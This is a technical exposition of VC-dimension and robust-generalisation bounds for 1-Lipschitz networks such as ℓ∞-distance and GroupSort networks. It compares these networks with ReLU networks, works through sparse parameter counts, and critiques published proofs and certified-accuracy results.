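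An approximation gives a weaker result that takes margins into account. Suppose that $A$ can label $m$ points in every possible way with outputs of absolute value at least $\gamma$, and that $B$ approximates every function in $A$ with an error below $\gamma$ at those points. The signs then agree, so $B$ also shatters the $m$ points, and $m$ is at most the VC dimension of $B$. But the VC dimension of $A$ also includes points that $A$ labels with tiny outputs, so bounding it requires an exact simulation, at least on finite sets.

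### Building a distance neuron from ReLU neurons

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, use a comparison to bound the VC dimension of ℓ∞-distance networks. A neuron in such a network has a list of weights $c_1, \dots, c_w$, one for each of its inputs, and a bias $b$. It outputs

$$u(x) = \max_{1 \leq j \leq w} |x_j - c_j| + b.$$

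The neuron has no separate activation function, because the absolute values and the maximum already make it non-linear. If each input changes by at most $r$, the output also changes by at most $r$, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

To see how ReLU neurons can do the same job, take a distance neuron with two inputs, and write $p = |x_1 - c_1|$ and $q = |x_2 - c_2|$. A first layer of four ReLU neurons computes

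$$\max(0, x_1 - c_1), \quad \max(0, c_1 - x_1), \quad \max(0, x_2 - c_2), \quad \max(0, c_2 - x_2).$$

At least one of the first two is zero and the other is the distance between $x_1$ and $c_1$, so they add up to $p$. The last two add up to $q$. A second layer of two neurons computes $\max(0, p - q)$ and $\max(0, q)$. If $p$ is larger, these are $p - q$ and $q$, which add up to $p$. Otherwise they are 0 and $q$. Their sum is therefore the larger of $p$ and $q$, and adding $b$ gives $u(x)$.

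For example, let $c = (0.2, 0.7)$ and $x = (0.5, 0.6)$. The first layer outputs 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.1, so $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$. The second layer outputs 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.3. If we change $x_2$ to 0.1, then $q$ becomes 0.6 and the second layer outputs 0 and 0.6, which sum to 0.6.

With more inputs, the network finds the largest difference as in a knockout tournament. It compares the differences in pairs, then compares the winners in pairs, and so on. If $w$ is a power of two, this takes $\log_2 w$ rounds after the first layer. The first layer has $2w$ ReLU neurons, and the rounds have $w$, $w/2$ and so on down to 2, which makes $4w - 2$ neurons in all. The construction by Zhang and colleagues differs only in detail. They treat the distance as the maximum of the $2w$ numbers $x_j - c_j$ and $c_j - x_j$, and for each comparison they use the identity

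$$\max(p, q) = \max(0, p - q) + \max(0, q) - \max(0, -q).$$

This takes three neurons per comparison, because it has to work for negative $q$ as well.

### The bound of order $L^2w^4$

Zhang and colleagues make the comparison in three lemmas. The first is the known VC-dimension bound of order $L^2w^2$, up to logarithmic factors, for fully connected ReLU networks.

In the second lemma, they show that for every weight vector with $d$ entries, a fully connected ReLU network with width of order $d$ and depth of order $\log d$ computes the distance to that vector. Their construction uses the same architecture for every weight vector, because the numbers $c_j$ appear only in the biases of the first layer and all other weights are fixed at 1, $-1$ or 0. The comparison requires a single architecture, which the lemma's statement alone does not guarantee.

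The third lemma puts the pieces together. Each of the $w$ neurons in a distance layer has its own weights, so each needs its own copy of the simulation. A layer of $w$ distance neurons therefore becomes a block of ReLU layers with width of order $w^2$ and depth of order $\log w$. The blocks can follow one another directly, because the output of a distance neuron is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs plus a constant, and the next block starts by taking weighted sums. The whole network becomes a ReLU network with width of order $w^2$ and depth of order $L\log w$. Substituting these values into the first lemma gives

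$$v \;\leq\; \tilde O\big((L\log w)^2\,(w^2)^2\big) \;=\; \tilde O(L^2w^4),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The dependence on depth is the same as for a ReLU network of the same shape, but the power of the width is twice as large. Zhang and colleagues use this bound in their theorem on robust error.

### Counting only the connections in use

The power $w^4$ comes from treating the simulating network as fully connected, but the network is very sparse. Each neuron in the tournament receives at most four connections, however large $w$ is. Zhang and colleagues don't pursue this, but we get a better bound by combining their construction with the general theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which counts only the connections present.

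We can count them for one distance neuron with $w$ inputs. In the first layer of its simulation, each of the $2w$ ReLU neurons receives at most two connections, since each input is itself the sum of two ReLU outputs from the block before. That makes at most $4w$ connections. There are $w - 1$ comparisons in the tournament, and each needs six connections: four for $\max(0, p - q)$, because $p$ and $q$ are both sums of two outputs, and two for $\max(0, q)$. Together with the biases, the total is below $14w$. The network has $Lw$ distance neurons, so the simulation has fewer than about $14Lw^2$ parameters in about $L(1 + \log_2 w)$ layers. The order $PL\log P$ then becomes

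$$Lw^2 \cdot L\log w \cdot \log(Lw) \;=\; L^2w^2\,\log w\,\log(Lw).$$

Up to logarithmic factors, this is $L^2w^2$, the same as for an ordinary ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $L$.

The difference is large at realistic sizes. For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues train a distance network with five layers and 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer. We need 14 ReLU layers to simulate one of these hidden layers, and the widest has about 52 million neurons. Fully connecting two neighbouring layers of that width would take 2.7 quadrillion weights, but the simulation uses fewer than 370 million parameters across all 14 layers. Counting only those parameters lowers the bound by a factor of order $w^2$, which is about 26 million here.

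A single distance neuron shows that the sparse count is more accurate. A neuron with $d$ inputs gives one label to the points inside a cube with sides parallel to the axes and the other label to the points outside. Cubes can't shatter $2d + 1$ points. To see this, pick a point with the largest value and a point with the smallest value in each coordinate. Any cube containing these points, of which there are at most $2d$, also contains all the others, so no cube can separate them from the rest. Cubes do shatter the $d$ points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the VC dimension is between $d$ and $2d$. Up to logarithmic factors, the fully connected comparison gives $d^2$ and the sparse one gives $d$.

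For whole networks, we can confirm the order $L^2w^2$ without any simulation. A distance neuron never adds its inputs together. It passes on one of them, shifted by a constant and possibly with its sign reversed. The output of the whole network on a given example is therefore always one of at most $(2w)^L$ expressions, because each layer selects one of $w$ inputs and one of two signs. Each expression is linear in the parameters, apart from a constant. Which of them is the actual output depends on comparisons between such expressions, and there are at most about $Lw(2w)^{2L}$ comparisons per example. Applying Warren's lemma to all comparisons on $m$ examples, with polynomials of degree 1 in $P$ variables, gives

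$$m \;\leq\; 1 + P\,\log_2\!\Big(\frac{2e\,m\,Lw\,(2w)^{2L}}{P}\Big)$$

up to constants, for any set of $m$ points that the network shatters. The main term is $2PL\log_2(2w)$. With $P$ of order $Lw^2$, the VC dimension is of order at most $L^2w^2\log w$, which has one logarithmic factor less than the comparison gives.

This bound could still be too high. Because the output of a distance network is always $x_j$ or $-x_j$ plus a constant, its decision boundary is made of flat pieces, each perpendicular to a coordinate axis. The network can't represent a slanted boundary such as $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ exactly, although it can approximate one with a fine staircase. ReLU networks don't have this restriction, so a distance network can't generally reproduce a ReLU network, and the lower bounds for ReLU networks don't carry over. Zhang and colleagues don't prove a lower bound for distance networks.

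### GroupSort networks

The comparison is much tighter for GroupSort networks, another kind of 1-Lipschitz network, which Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse introduced in 2019. Their neurons compute ordinary weighted sums, but each layer then divides the sums into groups and outputs every group in sorted order. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that with groups of two, this is the MaxMin function, which turns a pair $(p, q)$ into the larger number followed by the smaller. If every sum is 1-Lipschitz in the network's input, then so is every sorted output.

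Limits on the weights keep the sums 1-Lipschitz, but they also restrict which functions ReLU networks can represent. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, cite a result that ReLU networks with constrained weights cannot represent even the absolute value. The formula $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ adds two outputs with weight 1 each, for a total of 2, but their constraint limits the sum of the absolute weights entering a neuron to 1. A GroupSort network can sort the pair $(x, -x)$ and keep the larger number, which requires a single weight of 1.

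The ReLU network in a comparison doesn't have to obey the constraint, so it can simulate sorting easily. For each pair, it uses four neurons, which compute

$$\max(0, p - q), \quad \max(0, q - p), \quad \max(0, q), \quad \max(0, -q).$$

The third output minus the fourth equals $q$. Adding the first output to $q$ gives the larger of $p$ and $q$, and subtracting the second output from $q$ gives the smaller. With $p = 0.3$ and $q = -0.5$, for example, the four outputs are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.5. Then $q = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, the larger number is $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$, and the smaller is $-0.5 - 0 = -0.5$.

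Two GroupSort neurons thus become four ReLU neurons in a single layer. A GroupSort network of width $w$ and depth $L$ is contained in a fully connected ReLU network of width $2w$ and the same depth, so its VC dimension is of order at most $L^2w^2\log(wL)$. Larger groups, of size $k$, can be sorted in at most $k$ rounds of sorting neighbouring pairs, so the ReLU network's depth grows by a factor of at most $k$.

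Conversely, a GroupSort network of width $2w$ can simulate any ReLU network of width $w$ by setting every second sum to zero. This works because, as Tanielian and colleagues point out, sorting the pair $(x, 0)$ gives $\max(0, x)$ as its first output. The lower bound for fully connected ReLU networks therefore also holds for GroupSort networks, and their VC dimension grows as $L^2w^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

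One might expect the limits on the weights to reduce the VC dimension, but they don't. Multiplying all the numbers in a group by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. We can therefore scale down the weights of each layer until they meet the constraint, and scale the biases to match. The output shrinks by a positive factor and every label stays the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, make the same point about networks in general: dividing a network's output by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without moving its decision boundary. What the constraint does reduce is the margins. (In their experiments, Béthune and colleagues require the weight matrices to be orthogonal, which is stricter. The upper bound still applies to those networks, but the scaling argument doesn't, so their VC dimension could be lower.)

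### An exponential bound from counting pieces

Béthune and colleagues also use a different method to prove a VC-dimension bound for GroupSort networks with groups of two. The bound is of order $(d+1)2^U$, where $U$ is the number of neurons and $d$ is the input dimension.

Their proof counts the regions of input space on which the network is linear, apart from a constant. Each pair of neurons either keeps its two numbers in order or swaps them, so $U/2$ pairs divide the input space into at most $K = 2^{U/2}$ regions. The regions are convex, so at most $K(K-1)/2$ hyperplanes, one for each pair of regions, are enough to describe them all. By Sauer's lemma, each hyperplane can divide $m$ points in at most about $m^{d+1}$ ways. Within each region, the classifier is a half-space and can label the points there in at most about $m^{d+1}$ ways. Multiplying these counts gives at most about $m^{(d+1)K^2}$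 labellings, so the VC dimension is at most of order $(d+1)K^2 = (d+1)2^U$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof allows far too much freedom because it lets every hyperplane and half-space move independently, whereas in a network they all depend on the same $P$ parameters. The count of regions is also high. Tanielian and colleagues show that the number of linear pieces along a straight line grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

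We can compare the bounds for a network that Béthune and colleagues train to reproduce the distance from a snowflake-shaped curve in the plane. It has two inputs, five hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 67,000 parameters. By the result of Tanielian and colleagues, it has at most about 280 billion linear pieces along any line in the plane, while $2^{U/2}$ is about $2 \times 10^{96}$. The bound $(d+1)2^U$ is about $10^{193}$. If we replace the network with a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256 neurons, the explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues is about 18 million.

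We can get a tighter bound by applying their region-counting proof directly to the GroupSort network. Each pair of neurons contributes one polynomial, $p - q$, whose sign determines whether the pair swaps. Within a region of parameter space where none of these signs changes, every output is again a polynomial in the parameters, so the rest of the proof still works. This gives a bound of about 4 million. The bound from the ReLU comparison is about 4.5 times larger, mainly because the ReLU network has four times as many weights.

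Béthune and colleagues call their bound rough and expect that it can be strengthened. They note that the tighter bounds in the literature assume an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, which sorting doesn't do. The theorems as stated do require this, but comparison with a larger ReLU network avoids the requirement, losing a constant factor.

### Convolutions and pooling

In a convolutional network, many neurons in a layer use the same small set of weights at different places in the image. A fully connected network of the same width and depth can represent any convolutional network by setting the unused weights to zero and making each set of shared weights equal. Its VC dimension is therefore an upper bound on that of the convolutional network, but this bound does not account for weight sharing.

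The general theorem of Bartlett and colleagues counts one parameter for each connection, so it doesn't cover shared weights explicitly. But the bound also holds if we count each shared weight once, because the proof treats the parameters as variables of polynomials. A weight used in many places is still one variable, and repeating it doesn't raise the degree of the polynomials. The number of neurons still affects the bound, but only inside the logarithm.

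The values below are for an example network with ten convolutional layers, applied to a 28 by 28 pixel image. Each layer has one 3 by 3 filter and one bias. We leave out the output layer and treat the edges of the image like the rest.

| What we count | Parameters per layer | Bound on $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| All possible connections | 615,440 | 780 million |
| Connections in use, as independent weights | 7,840 | 9.9 million |
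| Each shared weight once | 10 | 13,000 |

The comparison with a fully connected network gives a bound about 60,000 times as high as the one that respects the sharing.

A ReLU network can compute pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values by a single number. The average is a weighted sum, and the network can compute the maximum by the tournament described above. It can also easily include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Since $x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, two extra ReLU neurons can carry each number past a layer.

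But this method requires a finite architecture to compare with. *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks* (2020) proves that a convolutional network with a pooling layer and no limit on the number of channels (different filters) has a VC dimension exponential in $d$. Weight sharing and pooling therefore don't guarantee a small VC dimension if the number of filters can grow freely.

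### Sigmoid and softmax units

Exact simulation works for distance, sorting and pooling because these functions are piecewise linear. Tanielian and colleagues cite a theorem that a ReLU network with depth of order $\log d$ can represent any continuous piecewise linear function of $d$ inputs. No ReLU network can match the sigmoid exactly on any interval, because the sigmoid is curved.

Restricting attention to finite sets, which helped with threshold neurons, doesn't help here, because no single ReLU architecture can produce all the labellings of even a small sigmoid network on every finite set. Let $s$ be the sigmoid, and consider the classifier given by the sign of $s(x_1) + s(x_2) - 1.2$. Its decision boundary is a curve in the plane. Suppose $m$ points lie along a bent part of this curve, alternately just on one side and just on the other, and each point is labelled by its side. The sigmoid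 network classifies them all correctly. A fixed ReLU architecture has a boundary made of a limited number of straight segments. If the points are close enough to the curve, each segment can separate only a few neighbouring points, so for large $m$ the ReLU network misclassifies some of them.

However, ReLU networks can approximate the sigmoid very efficiently. Bartlett and colleagues cite a construction for smooth functions of one variable in which the number of layers grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, although it uses threshold neurons as well as ReLUs. If the weights and inputs have a fixed limit, such an approximation bounds the number of points that a sigmoid network can shatter with margin $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the approximating network and the bound both grow without limit, so the upper bound $P^2U^2$ for sigmoid networks requires a different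 proof.

Whether the comparison with a ReLU network works for softmax depends on where softmax appears. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the last layer of a classifier, it doesn't change the predicted label, because the largest score stays the largest. In the attention layers of a transformer, the network uses softmax values as weights for averaging other numbers and passes the averages to later layers. These averages are curved functions of the scores, so the comparison fails for the same reason as with the sigmoid.

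## How does a VC bound become a robust guarantee for Lipschitz networks?

Zhang and colleagues use their VC-dimension bound to limit the robust error of ℓ∞-distance networks. Let $g$ be such a network with one output, width $w \geq d$ and depth $L$, and let $h$ be the classifier given by its sign. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2t^2}$ over the $n$ training examples, every such network satisfies

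$$R_r(h) \;\leq\; \frac{\#\{i : y_i\,g(x_i) \leq r + \gamma\}}{n} \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{Lw^2}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log\log_2(2/\gamma)}{n}} \;+\; \frac{t}{\sqrt n}$$

for every radius $r > 0$ and every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The first term is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $r + \gamma$, so $\gamma$ is an extra margin on top of the one that robustness requires. The second term depends on the size of the network. The third is tiny (about 0.006 for 50,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.01$), and the fourth sets the confidence level. The adversary appears only on the left, so we can compute the first term without searching for damaging changes to any input.

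### From robust error to training margins

The proof first bounds the robust risk by a probability that does not involve the adversary. A distance network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, so no ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most $r$ can change the predicted label of an example with margin above $r$. Therefore, as in the first section, $R_r(h) \leq \Pr[\,y\,g(x) \leq r\,]$.

How much the margin rule underestimates robust accuracy depends on the network. Attacks find some of the images that an adversary can alter to cause a misclassification, and the margin rule identifies images for which no adversary can do so, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two results. Zhang and colleagues tested a distance network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with $r = 8/255$. It classified 37.46% of the test images correctly under attack, and the margin rule certified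 33.30%, so the underestimate is at most about four percentage points. For a GroupSort network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they list 34% under attack and only 2% certified at $r = 0.3$. Both networks are 1-Lipschitz, but the margin rule may greatly underestimate the second one's robust accuracy.

The next step moves from the whole distribution to the training sample. It uses a margin bound that Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, developed for classes whose VC dimension is very large or infinite. Instead of counting the margins below $r$, we average a ramp function of the margin $a = y\,g(x)$:

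$$\varphi(a) = \min\{1,\; \max\{0,\; (r + \gamma - a)/\gamma\}\}.$$

It equals 1 up to $a = r$ and then falls in a straight line to 0 at $a = r + \gamma$. With $r = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, a margin of 0.12 counts as 0.6 of an error. The average of $\varphi$ over the distribution is at least $\Pr[\,y\,g(x) \leq r\,]$, and its average over the sample is at most the first term of the theorem. By the argument of Koltchinskii and Panchenko, the first average exceeds the second by at most

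$$\frac{4}{\gamma}\,\mathcal{R}_n + \frac{t}{\sqrt n}$$

for all networks at once, except with probability $e^{-2t^2}$. Here $\mathcal{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the networks' outputs, which measures how well they can match $n$ random coin flips. The factor $1/\gamma$ is the slope of the ramp, since a steeper ramp magnifies small differences between outputs. To allow any $\gamma$, we apply the bound to $\gamma = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on, with a smaller failure probability each time, and this produces the double logarithm.

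Finally, Zhang and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by the VC dimension, using the inequality from the first section:

$$\mathcal{R}_n \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2v\log(en/v)}{n}}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, $v$ is of order at most $L^2w^4$. Taking the square root and dividing by $\gamma\sqrt n$ gives a network term of $Lw^2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. To keep this term constant, we need four times as many examples if we double the depth, and 16 times as many if we double the width. With the sparse count from the previous section, $v$ is of order $L^2w^2$ and the term becomes $Lw/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, so doubling the width also requires only four times as many examples.

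### A gap in the Rademacher step

The last inequality is correct for classifiers with outputs $\pm 1$, but Zhang and colleagues apply it to the real-valued outputs of $g$, for which it can fail. For example, a single distance neuron on the line, $|x - c| + b$, has VC dimension 2. But $b$ can be any real number, so unless the coin flips cancel, increasing the size of $b$, with the right sign, makes their correlation with the neuron's outputs arbitrarily large. The Rademacher complexity is therefore infinite. Koltchinskii and Panchenko exclude this case by assuming that the functions in the class take a bounded range of values at each input, and a free output bias violates that assumption.

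Bounded outputs are enough to repair the proof. von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, observe that a function that takes both signs on a bounded space can't exceed the diameter of the space times its Lipschitz constant. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ diameter is 1. Every distance network that uses both labels therefore has outputs between $-1$ and 1, and we can write

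$$g(x) = -1 + \int_{-1}^{1} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x) > s\,]\,ds.$$

For each $s$, the function under the integral is a classifier from the same architecture, with $s$ subtracted from the output bias. The inequality for $\pm 1$ outputs applies to each classifier, and integrating over $s$ gives the inequality that Zhang and colleagues need. If the architecture had no output bias, we would have to replace the VC dimension with the pseudodimension, which allows thresholds other than zero.

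There is also a shorter proof, which doesn't need $\gamma$ at all. Consider which of the $n$ training examples have margin at most $r$. For an example with label $+1$, this depends on the sign of $g - r$, and for one with label $-1$, on the sign of $g + r$. Both functions belong to the same architecture, since we only have to shift the output bias. Each group of examples therefore has at most $\Pi_H(n)$ patterns, and together they have at most $\Pi_H(n)^2$. The standard VC argument then gives, for $n \geq v$,

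$$R_r(h) \;\leq\; \frac{\#\{i : y_i\,g(x_i) \leq r\}}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{v\log(en/v)}{n}} + \frac{t}{\sqrt n}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-2t^2}$. This holds for all $r$ simultaneously, whereas the margin lemma in the published proof is for one fixed $r$.

The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds, but it is weaker than necessary. A margin bound is useful despite its factor of $1/\gamma$ when the Rademacher complexity is much smaller than the VC dimension suggests, for instance because the weights are small. Zhang and colleagues bound the complexity by the VC dimension, so their result includes the factor without this advantage.

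### Dependence on the input dimension

The bound in Zhang and colleagues' theorem grows with the dimension $d$, because the theorem assumes $w \geq d$ and the network term is therefore at least of order $Ld^2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. At a fixed depth and margin, the number of examples required grows at least as fast as $d^4$, or $d^2$ with the sparse count. Zhang and colleagues call the theorem dimension-free because $d$ doesn't appear explicitly in the bound.

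We can't drop the assumption, because a single distance neuron with $d$ inputs has a VC dimension of at least $d$. No VC bound in terms of width and depth alone can therefore hold for networks much narrower than their input. The dependence on $d$ is still polynomial, however, and for a fixed architecture the network term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for any $d$.

The bound can also depend on the input dimension $d$ through the depth $L$. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that distance networks of width $d + 2$ can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region to within $\varepsilon$. They place a pyramid-shaped function at every point of a grid with spacing $\varepsilon/2$, and the network computes the maximum of these functions by processing them one at a time. On the unit cube, there are about $(2/\varepsilon)^d$ grid points, and the depth grows at least in proportion to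 that number. If we used this construction to learn an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function, the factor $L$ in the bound would be exponential in $d$.

### The bound for a CIFAR-10 network

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train a network with 6 layers and 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer. There are 50,000 training images, each with $d = 3{,}072$ numbers, so the network is wide enough for the theorem. If we set $\gamma = 1$ and leave out constants and logarithms, the network term is

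$$\frac{6 \cdot 5120^2}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 700{,}000.$$

The sparse count reduces this to about 137. An error rate is at most 1, so neither number gives a useful bound on the robust error of this network.

The choice $\gamma = 1$ is also too large. No two images differ by more than 1 in any pixel value, so a network with a margin above 1 on one image gives the same label to every possible image. More generally, two images with different labels can both have margins above $r + \gamma$ only if they are more than $2(r + \gamma)$ apart. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, cite measurements that put the closest differently labelled CIFAR-10 images about 0.21 apart. For every training image to have a margin above $r + \gamma$ at $r = 8/255$, $\gamma$ must therefore be below about 0.075. The table shows how this affects the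 network term, and how many examples would reduce it to 0.1.

| Network term | $\gamma$ | Value at $n = 50{,}000$ | Examples needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Lw^2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, as published | 1 | 700,000 | $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ |
| $Lw^2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, as published | 0.075 | 9.4 million | $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| $Lw/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, sparse count | 1 | 137 | 94 billion |
| $Lw/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, sparse count | 0.075 | 1,800 | 17 trillion |
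| $Lw/\sqrt n$, sparse count, shorter proof | none | 137 | 94 billion |

These figures are optimistic because they omit large constants. In the version of the margin bound that Zhang and colleagues quote, the Rademacher complexity has a factor of $48/\gamma$. We can put the constants back for the shorter proof. The direct count of comparisons in the previous section gives a VC dimension of at most roughly 20 billion for this network, and the network term then falls to 0.1 only at about 80 trillion examples.

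Depth seems to matter less in practice than in the bound. Zhang and colleagues trained distance networks with 5 to 10 layers on CIFAR-10, initialised so that each new layer starts by passing its input on unchanged. With 5 layers, accuracy on unaltered images was 65.93% in training and 56.56% on the test set, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. With 10 layers, it was 68.84% and 57.18%, a gap of 11.7 points. The gap grew by about a quarter, while the network term in the bound doubles. These results don't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper bound and concerns robust error, but they provide no evidence that the bound is tight.

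### Certified accuracy

The theorem doesn't cover the networks that gave Zhang and colleagues their best results in 2021. They replaced the last layer of a distance network with a small conventional network of two layers. With this combination, they certified 93.09% of MNIST test images at $r = 0.3$ and 35.42% of CIFAR-10 test images at $r = 8/255$.

Certifying an image involves using the distance network's Lipschitz property to confine its outputs to a ball of radius $r$, then calculating, layer by layer, how far the conventional network's outputs can vary over that ball. The combined network needn't be 1-Lipschitz, so the first step of the proof fails.

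A second reason the theorem does not apply to TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, is that the images have 9,408 input values after cropping, more than the width of 5,120. The combined network certified 16.31% of the images at $r = 1/255$.

Plain distance networks have the required Lipschitz property and, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the required width. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later trained them much more successfully, with the best results published at the time.

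| Network | MNIST, $r = 0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $r = 8/255$ | 1-Lipschitz throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network, first training method | 92.64% | 33.30% | yes |
| Distance network with a conventional network on top | 93.09% | 35.42% | not in general |
| Distance network, improved training method | 93.20% | 40.06% | yes |

The improvement came from the loss function. A distance neuron's output depends only on the largest coordinate difference, so most weights receive no gradient. Both methods therefore start training with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm with $p = 8$, and gradually raise $p$ towards infinity. But the smoother network is far from 1-Lipschitz. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues calculate a Lipschitz bound of 568 for the CIFAR-10 architecture at $p = 8$, so a large margin early in training is weak evidence of robustness.

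The first method used a hinge loss, which stops increasing an example's margin once it reaches a set threshold. In the paper on the improved method, a repeat of the first method on CIFAR-10 left only 1.62% of the training images above that threshold. No distance network could bring all of them above it, because the right output had to exceed the largest other output by 80/255. This requires differently labelled images to be more than 80/255 apart, and the closest pair is only about 54/255 apart. The improved method's loss starts as cross-entropy, which keeps enlarging margins without a threshold, and gradually shifts to a hinge loss that ignores misclassified images.

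The theorem covers only two-class networks, and these networks have ten classes, but the shorter proof extends to them easily. We define the margin as half the difference between the correct class's output and the largest other output, and split the examples into ten groups by label. For each group, a slightly larger ReLU network can compute the margin, so the number of patterns is at most the product of ten growth functions instead of two. This slightly more than doubles the network term.

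For a single trained network, though, a test set gives a much stronger guarantee than any of these bounds. The network either classifies a random image correctly with a margin above $r$ or does not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 test images, the certified accuracy on the test set is within 1.4 percentage points of its true value with probability 95%, provided nobody used those images to choose the network. The true robust accuracy is at least as high as the true certified accuracy. The VC bound instead covers every network in the class, before anyone has tested one.

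### Averages of several networks

A weighted average of 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Li, Xin and Zhang (2021), in *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*, use this to extend the theorem to ensembles of distance networks. Their bound has the same network term, $Lw^2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, however many networks the ensemble contains. Averaging leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged because an average can't match random coin flips better than its best member does. The proof relies on the published theorem, so it needs the same repair of requiring the members' outputs to be bounded.

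The extra margin $\gamma$ becomes useful for large ensembles. An ensemble of $k$ networks has $k$ times as many parameters as a single network, so its network term grows as $\sqrt k$ if we count patterns directly, as in the shorter proof. The margin-based term doesn't grow with $k$ but contains $1/\gamma$, which is about 13 for $\gamma = 0.075$. If both terms use the sparse count, the margin-based one is smaller only for ensembles of more than about 180 networks (again ignoring constants), and Li and colleagues used five or ten.

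They also argue that larger ensembles have better margins on the training set. They assume that each member is an independent result of the same random training procedure, with margins between 0 and 1 on all training examples. By a concentration inequality, the ensemble's margin on every example is then, except with probability $\eta$, at least its expected value minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\eta)}{2k}}.$$

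With 50,000 examples, $\eta = 0.05$ and ten networks, this is 0.83, far larger than any margin possible on all of CIFAR-10. Reducing it to 0.075 would take about 1,200 networks.

The experiments are hard to interpret. On MNIST, an ensemble of five plain distance networks, each trained with a moving average of its weights, certified 92.42% of the test images, while a single network without the moving average certified 92.61%. Ensembles of ten small convolutional networks did better than single ones, certifying 33.42% of images on CIFAR-10 compared with 29.54%, but these networks have conventional layers on top, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But Li and colleagues also report that the same CIFAR-10 ensemble classified only 31.38% of images correctly under attack. An attack can't succeed on a certified image, so accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy at the same radius.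 Either at least one figure is wrong or the two refer to different settings.

### Bounds for all 1-Lipschitz functions

A bound for the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions covers 1-Lipschitz networks of every width and depth. von Luxburg and Bousquet study large-margin classification with this class, looking for the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant whose margin is at least 1 on every training example. If this constant is $\lambda$, every training point is at least $1/\lambda$ from the decision boundary. One solution over all Lipschitz functions is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, while allowing only linear functions gives the support vector machine. They suggest restricting the class to avoid overfitting, and fixing a network's width and depth is one way to restrict it.

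Without a margin requirement, the whole class has infinite VC dimension. Béthune and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain wherever $|g(x)| < \gamma$. Two points can then get different labels only if they are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Conversely, if all points in a set are at least that far apart, a 1-Lipschitz function exists for every choice of labels. The VC dimension is thus the largest number of points that fit into the input region $X$ at pairwise distances of at least $2\gamma$. In the Euclidean norm, Béthune and colleagues put it between

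$$\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d \frac{\mathrm{vol}(X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{3}{\gamma}\right)^d \frac{\mathrm{vol}(X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)},$$

where $B$ is the unit ball. (The lower limit is slightly too high. In the plane, even the densest arrangement falls about 9% short of it when $\gamma$ is small. Replacing $1/\gamma$ by $1/(2\gamma)$ corrects this.)

For the ℓ∞ norm on the unit cube, the exact number is $(\lfloor 1/(2\gamma) \rfloor + 1)^d$. With $\gamma = 8/255$ and CIFAR-10's dimension of $d = 3072$, this is $16^{3072}$, or about $10^{3699}$.

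Béthune and colleagues conclude that 1-Lipschitz networks can be as large as we want without a risk of overfitting, as long as we choose the margin appropriately. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it requires more than $10^{3699}$ examples, so it doesn't rule out overfitting in a network trained on 50,000. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on images with random labels, so the Lipschitz property alone doesn't prevent a network from memorising its training set.

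Error bounds for the whole class have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that they shrink only as $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, where $d = 3072$, this factor is 0.996 at 50,000 examples, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many examples. Ignoring constants, the network term from the sparse count falls below this factor only at about a billion examples.

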